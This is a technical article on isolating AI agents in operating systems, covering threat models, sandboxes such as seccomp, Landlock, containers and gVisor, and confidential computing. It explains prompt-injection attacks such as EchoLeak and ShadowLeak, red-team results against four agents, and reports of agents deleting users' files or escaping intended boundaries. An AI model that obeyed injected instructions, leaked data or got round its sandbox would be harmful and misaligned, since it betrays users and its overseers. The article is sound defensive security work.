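# Isolation Tiers, Threat Models and Confidential Computing for AI Agents in an Operating System

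## Agents, operating systems and the boundaries between them

An operating system shares one computer among many programs and stops them from reading or damaging each other's data. Its designers assumed that a program's authors would write out every step in advance, but in an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools over many steps. Nobody can list beforehand the files an agent will open or the machines it will contact. Operators therefore put an isolation boundary around the agent, a mechanism that separates it from whatever it must not reach. These boundaries come in several tiers, from a filter on one running program to a virtual machine whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. Such a virtual machine relies on confidential computing, in which hardware protects data during processing from the host, meaning the machine and the privileged software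 and administrators that control it.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself cannot open a file or send a message. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and returns a probability for each possible next token, with no side effects and no persistent state. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, supplies the rest. It assembles the model's input, calls the model and executes the tool calls the model requests.

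InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, as a loop. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The harness combines its standing instructions, the request and some project files into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call to run the test. The harness runs the test, adds the error message to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a tool call, or until the loop reaches a time or spending limit. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that the number of rounds, their cost and the path through them depend on the model's output at each step, so the platform cannot know them in advance.

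The tools are whatever the harness can execute, such as shell commands, database queries, calls to web services and messages to other agents. Short-term memory is the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at one call. Long-term memory consists of files, notes and databases that later sessions load again. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens the tools use to log in to other systems. An agent's authority is everything it may read, change or send, including what its credentials give it access to.

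The model often runs on another machine. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex CLI gets the model's output by sending HTTP requests to an online interface. A boundary on the programmer's computer therefore encloses the harness and the tools but not the model, and any file the agent reads may leave through the boundary as part of the next prompt. Anthropic's Managed Agents service splits the agent further. *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, also from Anthropic, explains that the service runs the harness apart from the sandbox (the restricted environment for executing code) and links the two through an append-only record of the whole session. In the older design, the generated code ran beside the credentials.

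Harnesses also change quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how its engineers added context resets to the harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, and warns that such workarounds go stale as models improve. A security boundary that depended on the details of one harness would need a new review at each revision, which is a fair argument for placing the boundary lower down, in the operating system.

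An agent needs a boundary because the model in its loop receives standing instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents, and, as Li and colleagues stress, cannot tell them apart. An attacker can write an instruction into a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. By default, the resulting action runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

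### Three agents on a rented server

One example will serve throughout. A firm rents a server from a hosting company and runs three agents on it.

The coding agent writes programs and runs them on the server, so the server executes code that no person has read. To answer staff questions and handle correspondence, the assistant reads mail and web pages from outside the firm, any of which may contain text written by an attacker. The payroll agent comes from another supplier. It holds private records, such as salaries and bank details, and follows a secret prompt, a set of standing instructions that the supplier does not want the firm or anyone else to copy.

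The hosting company owns the server, and the firm's administrators run its operating system. To the payroll supplier, the hosting company and the administrators are both part of the host. The harnesses and tools of all three agents run on this server, wherever the models run.

### Kernel, hypervisor and trusted computing base

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and gives all other programs access to memory, files and network connections. A process is a running program that has its own private memory and runs with its owner's permissions. When a process needs anything beyond that memory, it makes a request to the kernel, called a system call. Steinder and Franke describe the system call as the only legal way for ordinary programs to cross into the kernel. A hypervisor works at a lower level than the kernel and divides one physical machine into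 several virtual machines, each with its own kernel.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the coding agent runs as an ordinary process, the guarantee that it cannot read the payroll records depends on the entire kernel and the processor, and one exploitable kernel flaw can be enough to break it. If the agent runs inside a virtual machine, an attacker who defeats the agent's own kernel must still get past the hypervisor.

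In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) draw the same boundary for a system of agents. They place the policy engine, permission checks, sandbox controls and audit log inside the trusted computing base. The language model stays outside, along with any other model that retrieves, summarises or classifies text. The trusted components treat model output as a proposal, and only they can turn it into an action. Sharma and Shah concede that some policies, such as those on sensitive data, may still need a probabilistic classifier outside the trusted computing base to recognise the data, so the system may enforce a rule correctly on data that has been mislabelled.

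### What "AI-native operating system" means

Engineers and researchers use this phrase, and close relatives such as "agent operating system", for rather different things.

Microsoft starts from a conventional operating system and adds facilities for agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes how Windows can give an agent its own account and run it in a container, a restricted environment with its own rules on file and network access. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reports that these containers became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026. The separate account matters as much as the container because it lets Windows attribute an action to the agent rather than the user.

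Others mean a layer above the kernel that checks what agents do. Zou, Guo and colleagues' *AgentKernel* (2026) uses the term "AI-Native OS" for such a layer combined with the traditional kernel. They argue that the layer is needed because a prompt injection is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. Sharma and Shah propose a similar layer that requires no changes to the kernel. Steinder and Franke, who work at IBM, argue that agents still lack a common platform. They compare this to the dozens of incompatible Unix systems that existed before POSIX, the standard that let one program run on many of them, and to the competing cloud tools that preceded Kubernetes, now the common platform for running software across many machines. They propose thirteen basic building blocks for an agent platform, which would enforce rules that an agent could ignore if they were only written in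 its prompt. The first workshop on the subject took place only in March 2026, and the AgenticOS workshop's *Agentic OS* (2026) was still calling for papers to define the basic abstractions and isolation models.

Li and colleagues treat the agent itself as the operating system. A coding agent, they argue, does an operating system's work because it divides the host's resources among several activities, controls access to them through a fixed interface (the tool call) and keeps state between sessions. They looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating system textbooks. Only 11 carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. They also ran thirteen experiments on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. One finding was that after the file tool blocked a write, the same write succeeded through the shell.

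The analogy is limited because "Ring 0" is the processor's most privileged mode, which normally belongs to the kernel, while the host's kernel restricts an agent running under a user's account to what that user can do. The shell experiment is still useful evidence about where to put a check. A rule inside one tool covers only that tool, but the file tool and the shell must both make a system call to write a file, so a rule in the kernel covers both.

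Here, an AI-native operating system means an operating system, or a layer joined to one, that treats agents as principals with their own identity, permissions and isolation. A principal is a party to which a system grants permissions, such as a user account. The definition includes Windows with its agent accounts and the checking layers above a kernel, but excludes agents treated as operating systems in their own right.

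### The confinement problem

The problem of running an untrusted program is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives data to a service, a program written by someone else. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading data the customer had not granted it, but the service could still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. Wrong answers would give the customer evidence of the first failure, but there would usually be no sign of the second. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak the data it is given. Lampson does not require that the program still work when confined.

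He sorts the ways a service can leak data into three groups. Storage channels are places that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file in the service owner's directory. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as a bill, where a dishonest service can encode a few bits of the customer's data in the figures. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a program running alongside can detect the pattern from the speed of the machine. The signal is noisy, but with suitable encoding the data gets through as long as the effect is not zero.

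One of the storage channels lets a service leak data even if it has permission only to read files. Some systems forbid one program to write a file while another has it open for reading. Whether a file is open can therefore represent one bit, which the service can set and a program run by the service's owner can test. Three files are enough to send a series of bits. The service sets the first file to the bit it is sending and uses the second to signal that the bit is ready. The owner's program records the bit and acknowledges it with the third. Both sides then reset their signals and go on to the next bit.

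Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program keeps no memory between calls and "shall make no calls on any other program". He calls this quite impractical, because even a request to the supervisor (roughly what is now the kernel) can leak information. In his workable version, the confined program may call a supervisor that the customer trusts, but any untrusted program it calls must also be confined. For the bill and the covert channels, he adds masking, in which the customer determines everything the program feeds into them. The supervisor enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk traffic. Where the overhead is too high, the customer can settle for a limit on how much leaks.

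Agents strain almost all of these conditions. Many keep memory between sessions on purpose. An agent with a remote model calls an outside program at every step, so under Lampson's rule the firm must either trust the model's provider or confine it. Masking is the hardest condition for agents to meet. A customer can work out a bill in advance from a published price list, but nobody can fix in advance the wording of a letter that the assistant is meant to write, and the letter can leak far more than a few bits. Lampson's leak goes to the owner of the service, but after a prompt injection the data may go to a stranger who merely sent the firm an e-mail, even if the assistant's supplier is honest.

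### Three directions of protection

Isolation on the rented server has to work in more than one direction.

The host needs protection from the agents. Code generated by the coding agent must not alter the kernel, read the administrators' keys or use up the machine's memory, whether because of an attack or an ordinary bug. Operating systems have traditionally provided this protection, and most sandboxes for agents address this need.

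The agents need protection from one another. If an attacker takes control of the assistant through a hostile e-mail, the assistant should still be unable to reach the payroll records or the coding agent's credentials. Separate accounts and memory block the obvious routes. Shared files, messages between agents and the load on a shared processor remain open unless they are also restricted, as one would expect from Lampson's list.

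Sometimes an agent also needs protection from the host. Lampson noted that a service may be proprietary or have private data of its own, and so must be protected from its customer, but he set this case aside. His solution for protecting the customer relies on a supervisor that the customer trusts, and the payroll supplier has no such supervisor. On an ordinary server, the kernel can read the memory of every process and the hypervisor can read that of every virtual machine, so an administrator who controls either can copy the secret prompt and the salaries. Stronger isolation around the payroll agent doesn't prevent this if the host can still read the agent's memory. Confidential computing is meant to block that access. The drawback for the firm is that its own administrators can't inspect the agent's memory either, even when they suspect that the agent is misbehaving.

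## What a threat model for agents must state

The firm and the payroll supplier could disagree about whether the same rented server is secure, because the firm trusts its own administrators and worries about hostile e-mail, while the supplier worries about those administrators. A threat model makes the question answerable by stating what needs protection, from whom and on what assumptions. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for engineers who write internet standards, defines a threat model by the information, computing power and control of the system that a designer assumes an attacker has. A threat model should also rule some threats "explicitly out of scope", because nearly every system fails against an attacker with enough determination and resources.

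### The five entries

A threat model for agents must state the assets to protect, the adversaries, what each adversary can do, the components the system trusts, and the attacks that are out of scope.

An agent puts other assets at risk besides data. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that delegate work to other agents, also lists tools, cloud resources, outgoing channels such as e-mail, irreversible actions such as bank transfers and deletions, and the audit trail. The audit trail is an asset because an agent that can edit its own log can hide its other actions.

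A threat model must list adversaries and their abilities separately, since the same adversary may be harmless or dangerous depending on what it can do. In *Bounded Agents*, the attacker can plant text in what an agent reads, take over one member of a chain of agents, probe for limits by watching which actions succeed, and keep this influence for a whole session. The baseline assumes that only one member is compromised. A design in which one agent checks another could satisfy that assumption and still fail in practice if both agents read the same hostile web page. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system architecture for agents, adds the easily overlooked ability to combine several permitted operations into an effect that nobody intended.

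The trusted components make up the trusted computing base, and a complete list of them is often long. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime that checks agents' permissions, lists the host operating system, the Python interpreter, the storage software and any human operator who approves an action. Enabling the graphical interface adds that interface and its entire software supply chain to the list.

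A threat model's exclusions must be consistent with its list of trusted components. Zou and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing or power use) and compromise of the host's kernel from AgentKernel's threat model. They list only one part of that kernel as trusted, the eBPF subsystem, which runs small monitoring programs inside it. But a conventional kernel runs all its parts with the same privileges, so an attacker who exploits a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could disable the monitoring. Excluding kernel compromise therefore means, in effect, trusting the whole kernel. *AgenticOS* puts covert channels in scope, so the two designs are meant to stop different attacks even though both are operating systems for agents.

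Whether a kernel's behavior is safe can depend on the threat model. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes two threat models for the Linux kernel. In the traditional one, attackers run ordinary programs or come in over a network, and the kernel trusts the hardware and firmware. In the model for a kernel inside a confidential virtual machine, the host is also a possible adversary, and the assets are the kernel's private memory and execution state. A kernel that accepts the time of day from its host behaves correctly under the traditional model, but under the confidential computing model it gives a possible adversary a way to influence the kernel. The paper leaves out denial of service because the host can always withhold processor time or memory.

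Nobody can check a claim that an agent is secure until all five entries are filled in. Suppose the payroll agent runs in an ordinary virtual machine and somebody calls it secure. That may well be true if the asset is the host's kernel and the adversary is the agent. It may also be true if the asset is the salary records and the adversary is the assistant, provided the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw. It is false if the adversary is the hosting company.

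The entries are also of little use if a designer writes them to fit a finished product. Gutmann, in *Some Thoughts on Threat Modelling*, mocks the result as "Our threat model is whatever our application defends against". One of his examples is SSL, the protocol that first encrypted web shopping. Its designers assumed two honest parties and an eavesdropper trying to steal credit card numbers. Eavesdropping was very rare, and criminals set up fake websites instead. Rescorla and Korver describe a similar assumption for the internet in general, that the machines at each end are sound and the attacker controls the connection between them. This assumption fails for agents, because an encrypted connection still delivers a hostile e-mail to the assistant.

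### Seven adversaries

Agents can cause damage without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm by agents without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in a high number, but even a much lower one would justify an entry for the mistaken agent in the threat model. Such an agent can do anything its authority allows, but it is not trying to defeat the boundary around it.

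An agent captured by prompt injection keeps its authority but serves the attacker, who may only be able to put text where the agent will read it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the agent has already been captured and carries out the attacker's wishes under its own account and permissions. This is a sensible assumption for an operating system because the system's guarantees then don't depend on how well a particular model resists manipulation. *Agent libOS* likewise does not claim to stop hostile text from changing a model's plan.

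A malicious agent or plug-in is hostile from the moment of installation. Many agents accept "skills", packages of instructions that may include programs. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine (cited in Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*). An attacker whose code runs on the machine is in a much stronger position than one who can only send the agent text. Zou and colleagues consider a tool whose declared parameters pass inspection but which, once running, starts other programs or opens connections to send data out.

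The hostile neighbour is another agent on the same machine, and it may have been harmless until an attacker took control of it through an e-mail. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that, by default, any unsandboxed agent with tools can read, search and message the sessions of every other agent in the same installation. Sandboxing an agent limits what it can read, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts. If the firm ran its agents in one installation with these defaults and sandboxed only the payroll agent, the assistant could still read the payroll transcripts.

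A capable agent may also try to escape its confinement on its own, without an outside attacker or a malicious plug-in. According to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported in the summer of 2026 that frontier agents had gone beyond their intended boundaries while running with reduced safeguards. Such an agent can spend a long session testing the boundary, so a list of known attacks is a poor guide to what it can do, and a cautious designer assumes that it will try anything it can.

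The host's operator controls the hypervisor and the software that manages the machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, treats the operator as an adversary who can read and change unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic and manipulate how programs are scheduled.

An attacker with physical access can open the machine and attach equipment to it. Threat models for agents commonly leave out this attacker, as AgentKernel's does. Pirch and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read or write the memory chips, and Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a residual risk.

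### Data that redirects the program

Forough and colleagues give four reasons why agents need their own threat model, even though agents share containers, credentials and network connections with ordinary cloud services.

The most important difference between agents and ordinary services is in control flow, the order in which a program carries out its operations. An agent's model chooses each step after reading its context, so an attacker can redirect the agent with a document, without defeating any password or signature. A service checks whether a caller may use a particular operation, but many of an agent's permissions exist only as sentences in its instructions, and an attacker can write instructions as well. Agents also accumulate sensitive material across sessions. When one agent delegates to another, it passes on the user's intention as ordinary text, which every agent in the chain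 can misread or alter. No standard mechanism proves that the last action in the chain was within what the user authorised.

Prompt injection has a precedent in SQL injection, a technique attackers have long used to smuggle database commands into web forms. Forough and colleagues therefore go a little far in finding no meaningful counterpart in traditional services. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Pirch and colleagues point out that processors have a comparable protection, which marks an area of memory as either writable or executable. But no widely adopted method separates instructions from data in a model's context.

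As a result, one component can be both victim and attacker. Someone who takes control of the assistant through a hostile e-mail can expose its mail and credentials, and can also use it to attack the payroll agent on the same server. The assistant's requests still carry a valid identity and valid permissions, so they will pass an identity check. A threat model for the server must therefore list the assistant as both an asset and an adversary.

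### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, shows this happening in a widely used product. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it and named it EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) sets out the threat model. The attacker wants an organisation's internal files or messages. They have no account there and cannot query Copilot, but they can e-mail an employee. The employee sometimes uses Copilot for ordinary work, and Copilot can read any mail and files the employee can.

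The attacker sent the employee one e-mail containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal material, and the model followed the instructions. Its answer contained a web address that included the sensitive data. The employee's program fetched that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its rule restricting where images could load from.

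Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's high privileges no matter who starts it, and the e-mail to an unprivileged program that gets the privileged one to fetch data for it. A sandbox around Copilot would have made little difference, because the attack needed only the permissions Copilot already had to read the files and answer the employee.

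Aim's researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both published on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used for concrete data theft from a production system. But the theft was a demonstration by Aim's researchers, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, although both agreed that an attack required no privileges or user action.

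The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account. OpenAI's servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not record it. A firm that relies on an agent hosted by a provider has to count the provider's servers among the places where a leak can start.

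### Five layers and nine security goals

To make such cases comparable, Forough and colleagues divide an agent into five layers and name nine security goals. Eight of the goals each belong mainly to one layer, and the ninth, side-channel resistance, applies to all five layers.

| Layer | What happens there | Example of a threat | Security goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent takes in messages, documents and tool output | The host's operator reads a user's request | Input confidentiality |
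| Planning | The model chooses the next steps | The operator copies the system prompt or the model's weights | Model confidentiality; execution integrity (the intended code is what runs) |
| Memory | The agent keeps its context, history and stored documents | One customer's data turns up in another's session | Memory confidentiality |
| Action | The agent calls tools | Someone alters a tool call on its way | Tool-call integrity |
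| Coordination | Agents delegate and exchange messages | One agent impersonates another | Message authenticity; provenance (where a result came from); freshness (it is not an old message replayed) |
| All layers | | Timing reveals what the agent is processing | Side-channel resistance |

The division helps locate a failure. EchoLeak entered through perception, changed planning and left through action, so a defence that covered only memory would have missed it. The survey also compares hardware platforms and seven research systems against the goals. None of the seven systems fully covers freshness or side-channel resistance.

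The goals are narrow, as Forough and colleagues acknowledge. They cover the secrecy and integrity of the agent's machinery, chiefly against a hostile operator, and do not require the agent to act sensibly on what it reads. A system could keep every prompt secret from the hosting company and still send the salaries to a stranger who asked for them by e-mail.

### Four agents under test

Pirch and colleagues tested existing agents against an attacker with limited abilities. The attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings, and can send it messages or supply a skill, file or website that the agent will use, but has no direct access to the machine, its files or its memory chips. The researchers treat the language model as completely untrusted. They exclude attacks on the web page used to manage the agent and assume that the procedure for accepting a new contact is secure.

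The researchers tested four agents of different designs. OpenClaw is built for broad functionality, IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation of it, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The researchers ran each agent in its own virtual machine and restored the machine to a clean state before every test. Monitoring programs in the kernel watched for the forbidden event, such as a write to a protected file. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. All four agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, and mostly the recommended settings.

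The sixteen tests fall into five groups. The numbers below are successful attacks, so lower is better.

| Group of tests | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands and downloaded programs (2) | 2 | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills and memory (5) | 5 | 3 (2 not applicable) | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching the agent's code, settings and secrets (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
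| Unauthorised messages and web requests (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with logs and audits (2) | 2 | 1 (1 not applicable) | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 |
| All tests (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Two attacks worked on every agent. In one, a user obtained a secret that another user had given the agent. In the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to a third party.

NemoClaw's container stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets. All five attacks between users, skills and memory succeeded, because the attacker and the victim's data were both inside the container. A strong boundary around an agent therefore does not protect the people who share it from each other. IronClaw's low total may be misleading, since four of the tests did not apply to its smaller set of features.

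Pirch and colleagues also repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models, and conclude that the choice of model makes little difference for a substantial share of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this conclusion: with GPT-5.5, six of the seven successful attacks still worked, and in the seventh the agent returned only a redacted version of the other user's secret. On OpenClaw, however, GPT-5.5 cut the number of successful attacks from sixteen to five. The researchers did little to adapt their prompts to the new model, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the original score of sixteen reflects the model as well as the software around it.

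OpenClaw's developers would dispute some of these failures. Their trust model covers one operator or one team whose members trust each other, and anyone who can message the agent shares its authority. Users who do not trust each other need separate installations. The developers also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues therefore record a serious vulnerability when one user extracts another's secret, while OpenClaw treats this as a documented limitation because its trust model does not count users of the same agent as adversaries.

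OpenClaw's exclusion is legitimate, and the developers state it openly, but buyers must still check whether it suits them. Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be secure by default because ordinary users cannot be expected to know which settings matter. The firm would have to decide whether its whole staff is a mutually trusting team. If an employee might ask the shared assistant for a colleague's correspondence, the staff is not such a team, and a single OpenClaw installation does not fit the firm's threat model.

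### The entries for the three agents

For the agents on the rented server, the five entries might be as follows. The first two columns are from the firm's point of view, and the last is from the payroll supplier's.

| | Coding agent | Assistant | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | The host's kernel; the administrators' keys; source code; the other agents' data | Staff mail and files; the mail account and the right to write in the firm's name | Salaries and bank details; the secret prompt; the agent's credentials |
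| Adversaries | The agent itself, if mistaken, captured or seeking a way out; authors of malicious code it installs | Anyone who can send it mail or publish a page it reads; the agent once captured; malicious skills; staff prying into each other's mail | The hosting company; the firm's administrators; the other two agents |
| Abilities | Run any program inside the boundary; look for kernel flaws; use any connection left open | Put any text before the model; after capture, use all the assistant's tools and credentials | The host can read and change ordinary memory, intercept traffic and stop the agent; the neighbours can use shared files and messages |
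| Trusted components | Processor, firmware and hypervisor; hosting company; administrators | The same, plus the kernel and the software that checks outgoing messages; the model's provider, to keep prompts secret | Processor and its security firmware; the software inside the protected virtual machine; the model's provider, if the model runs elsewhere |
| Excluded attacks | Physical access; a hostile host; side channels | Physical access; a hostile host; tampering with the model's training | Denial of service by the host; invasive physical attacks; misuse of data after the agent has released it |

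The coding agent's column doesn't list the kernel as trusted because the code the agent runs could attack the kernel through system calls. Running this agent as an ordinary process would mean trusting the kernel, even if the threat model didn't say so. The assistant's column can list the kernel as trusted only as long as the assistant has no tool for running programs. With a command shell, a captured assistant could do what the coding agent can, so its column would need the same entries.

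The firm also needs its own threat model for the payroll agent. It should list the supplier as an adversary, because the agent is another company's program with access to every employee's bank details. Both threat models include the salaries as an asset to protect, but each lists as an adversary a party that is trusted in the other.

The supplier's weakest entry is the exclusion of physical attacks, because the supplier does not trust the hosting company, whose staff can physically open the server. Against such attacks, the supplier depends on its contract with the hosting company and on that company's reputation. The firm does trust the hosting company, so it can reasonably exclude physical attacks for the other two agents.

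## Isolation on a shared kernel

In shared-kernel isolation, the agent and the host use the same operating system kernel, which blocks the agent's forbidden requests. On the rented server, the coding agent's system calls go to the same kernel that serves the administrators and the other two agents.

Suppose the coding agent works in the directory `/work/project`. A test script the agent downloaded tries to open `/home/admin/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the private key an administrator uses to log in to other machines. Without further isolation, the kernel only checks whether the agent's account may read the file. If the administrator started the agent from their own account, the script can read the key.

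### From system-call filters to namespaces

Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, is a small program that the kernel runs each time a process makes a system call. It can allow the call, make it fail or kill the process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number and the values of its arguments but cannot follow pointers. A request to open a file gives the file's name as a pointer, the memory address where the name begins, so the filter cannot distinguish the key from a source file. It must allow the process to open both or neither, and a coding agent has to open source files to do its job.

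A seccomp filter can't read the file name, because the script could otherwise replace a harmless name with the key file's between the check and the opening. The filter can instead hand the call to a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the name, checks its copy, opens the file itself and places the open file in the agent's process. The kernel's developers warn that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and on its own seccomp is better suited to switching off system calls that a program never needs, which leaves less kernel code open to attack.

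Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism, controls access by path, and any process can use it to restrict itself. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that the process names the kinds of access it is giving up, then adds exceptions for particular directories. The coding agent's harness might allow reading and writing under `/work/project`, reading and running programs under `/usr`, and nothing else. When the script tries to read the key, the kernel finds no rule that covers the path and returns an error. NVIDIA notes that a link inside the project that points to the key gives no access either. Every process the agent starts inherits the rules and can add stricter ones but never remove any. The same rules therefore apply to the shell and the file tool, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiment.

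Landlock still has gaps. Its rules don't apply to files that a process opened before applying them, so a harness that reads its own credentials at the start must close that file before it runs generated code. Landlock also cannot yet restrict `stat`, which reports a file's size and date, or `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. The script could therefore learn that the key exists. If it ran under the administrator's account, it could also make the key readable to other accounts, which is one reason to give every agent its own account. Landlock doesn't restrict file locks either, so two agents that can read the same file could use a lock on it to signal one bit at a time, much as in Lampson's example from 1973.

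A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the whole machine normally shares. With a mount namespace, the firm can give the coding agent a file tree that contains only the project and the system's programs. The script's request fails because `/home/admin` does not exist in that tree. Other namespaces provide a separate list of processes or separate network connections.

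User namespaces let a process act as root, the administrator account, but only within the namespace. Any process can normally create one. Salaün points out that the process then holds all of root's powers inside it, which gives it more of the kernel to attack. Landlock's October 2026 documentation describes new rules that restrict both creating namespaces and using these powers.

Control groups limit the processor time, memory and number of processes that a group of programs can use. They keep a runaway test in the coding agent from starving the payroll agent, but they do not protect the key.

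The macOS equivalent is a sandbox called Seatbelt. Before starting the agent, a launcher gives the kernel a profile, which lists rules on files, network connections and communication with other programs. The kernel checks the script's request against the profile and refuses it. Child processes inherit the restrictions. Apple has deprecated the command that applies custom profiles, although Codex CLI and Claude Code have both used it. Seatbelt doesn't exist on Linux, so a firm whose programmers run the same agent on their Macs and on the Linux server must maintain two sets of rules.

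### Containers and the network proxy

A container combines several of these mechanisms. Docker, the best-known container software, gives each container its own namespaces, a control group, a reduced set of root's powers and a seccomp filter. The default filter, according to Docker, blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls. It blocks some because they would change resources that namespaces don't separate, such as the kernel's clock and its store of keys, which all containers share. It blocks others in response to known attacks. For example, attackers can use flaws in io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing, to break out of a container.

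The coding agent also needs the network to download packages and call its model. Landlock's network rules can't limit it to those destinations because they specify only port numbers. Encrypted web traffic generally uses port 443, whether it goes to a package registry or to an attacker.

The firm can instead force all traffic through a proxy, which opens connections for the agent. It gives the agent a network namespace whose only route leads to the proxy. A program in the container sends the proxy a request naming the destination, and the proxy connects and relays the data only if that name is on a list of permitted sites. A program that doesn't use the proxy can't reach any outside site. The traffic usually remains encrypted, so the proxy can check its destination but not its contents. If the list includes a site that accepts uploads from anyone, the agent can send the firm's source code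 there.

NVIDIA's OpenShell packages these mechanisms for agents but, as Open Source For You notes, adds no new isolation mechanism to the kernel. NemoClaw, one of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, runs on OpenShell. Each agent runs in a container, and NVIDIA divides the policy into four parts. *NVIDIA OpenShell and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the mechanism behind each part.

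| Part of the policy | Mechanism | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Landlock | No |
| Processes | Seccomp | No |
| Network | Proxy that checks each destination | Yes |
| Calls to the model | Interception of credentials and routing to approved providers | Yes |

The operator lists the paths the agent may read and those it may also write. According to NVIDIA, the agent cannot access any path missing from both lists. To change the lists, the operator must destroy the sandbox and create a new one. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a compromised agent or a hurried user from widening file access during a session.

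Landlock's rules apply to the process, not the container, so an agent that escapes through a badly configured mount still cannot open a key that the rules block. But an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel itself can disable Landlock, seccomp and the namespaces together. gVisor's developers put this more strongly, writing that with these mechanisms alone, the program is "only one system call away from host compromise". NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* states that container escape techniques cannot bypass Landlock and seccomp, which is true of only some escapes.

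### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host's. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program as far as the host is concerned. To the agent it behaves like Linux, because gVisor's developers have rewritten Linux's system calls, file systems, memory management and networking in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors.

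When the test script tries to open the key, gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can act on it. By default, it uses seccomp to trap every call instead of filtering some of them. The Sentry looks for the path in the sandbox's own file tree and returns a "no such file" error, because the firm has made only the project available. For a file in the project, the Sentry sends a request to a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more access to the host. The Gofer opens the file and passes it back open, so the Sentry can read it directly.

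The Sentry handles some calls without involving the host, such as looking up the script's process number in its own table. When it needs the host's kernel, it makes its own call and never passes on the script's. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry normally cannot open new files or create network sockets on the host, although two optional settings relax these limits. *Gvisor inside* (Shen, 2018) reports that the Sentry's own filter allowed 55 host system calls in an early version. Docker's default filter allows more than 250. To escape, an attacker would ordinarily have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the few calls still allowed, which is why gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes a two-layer sandbox.

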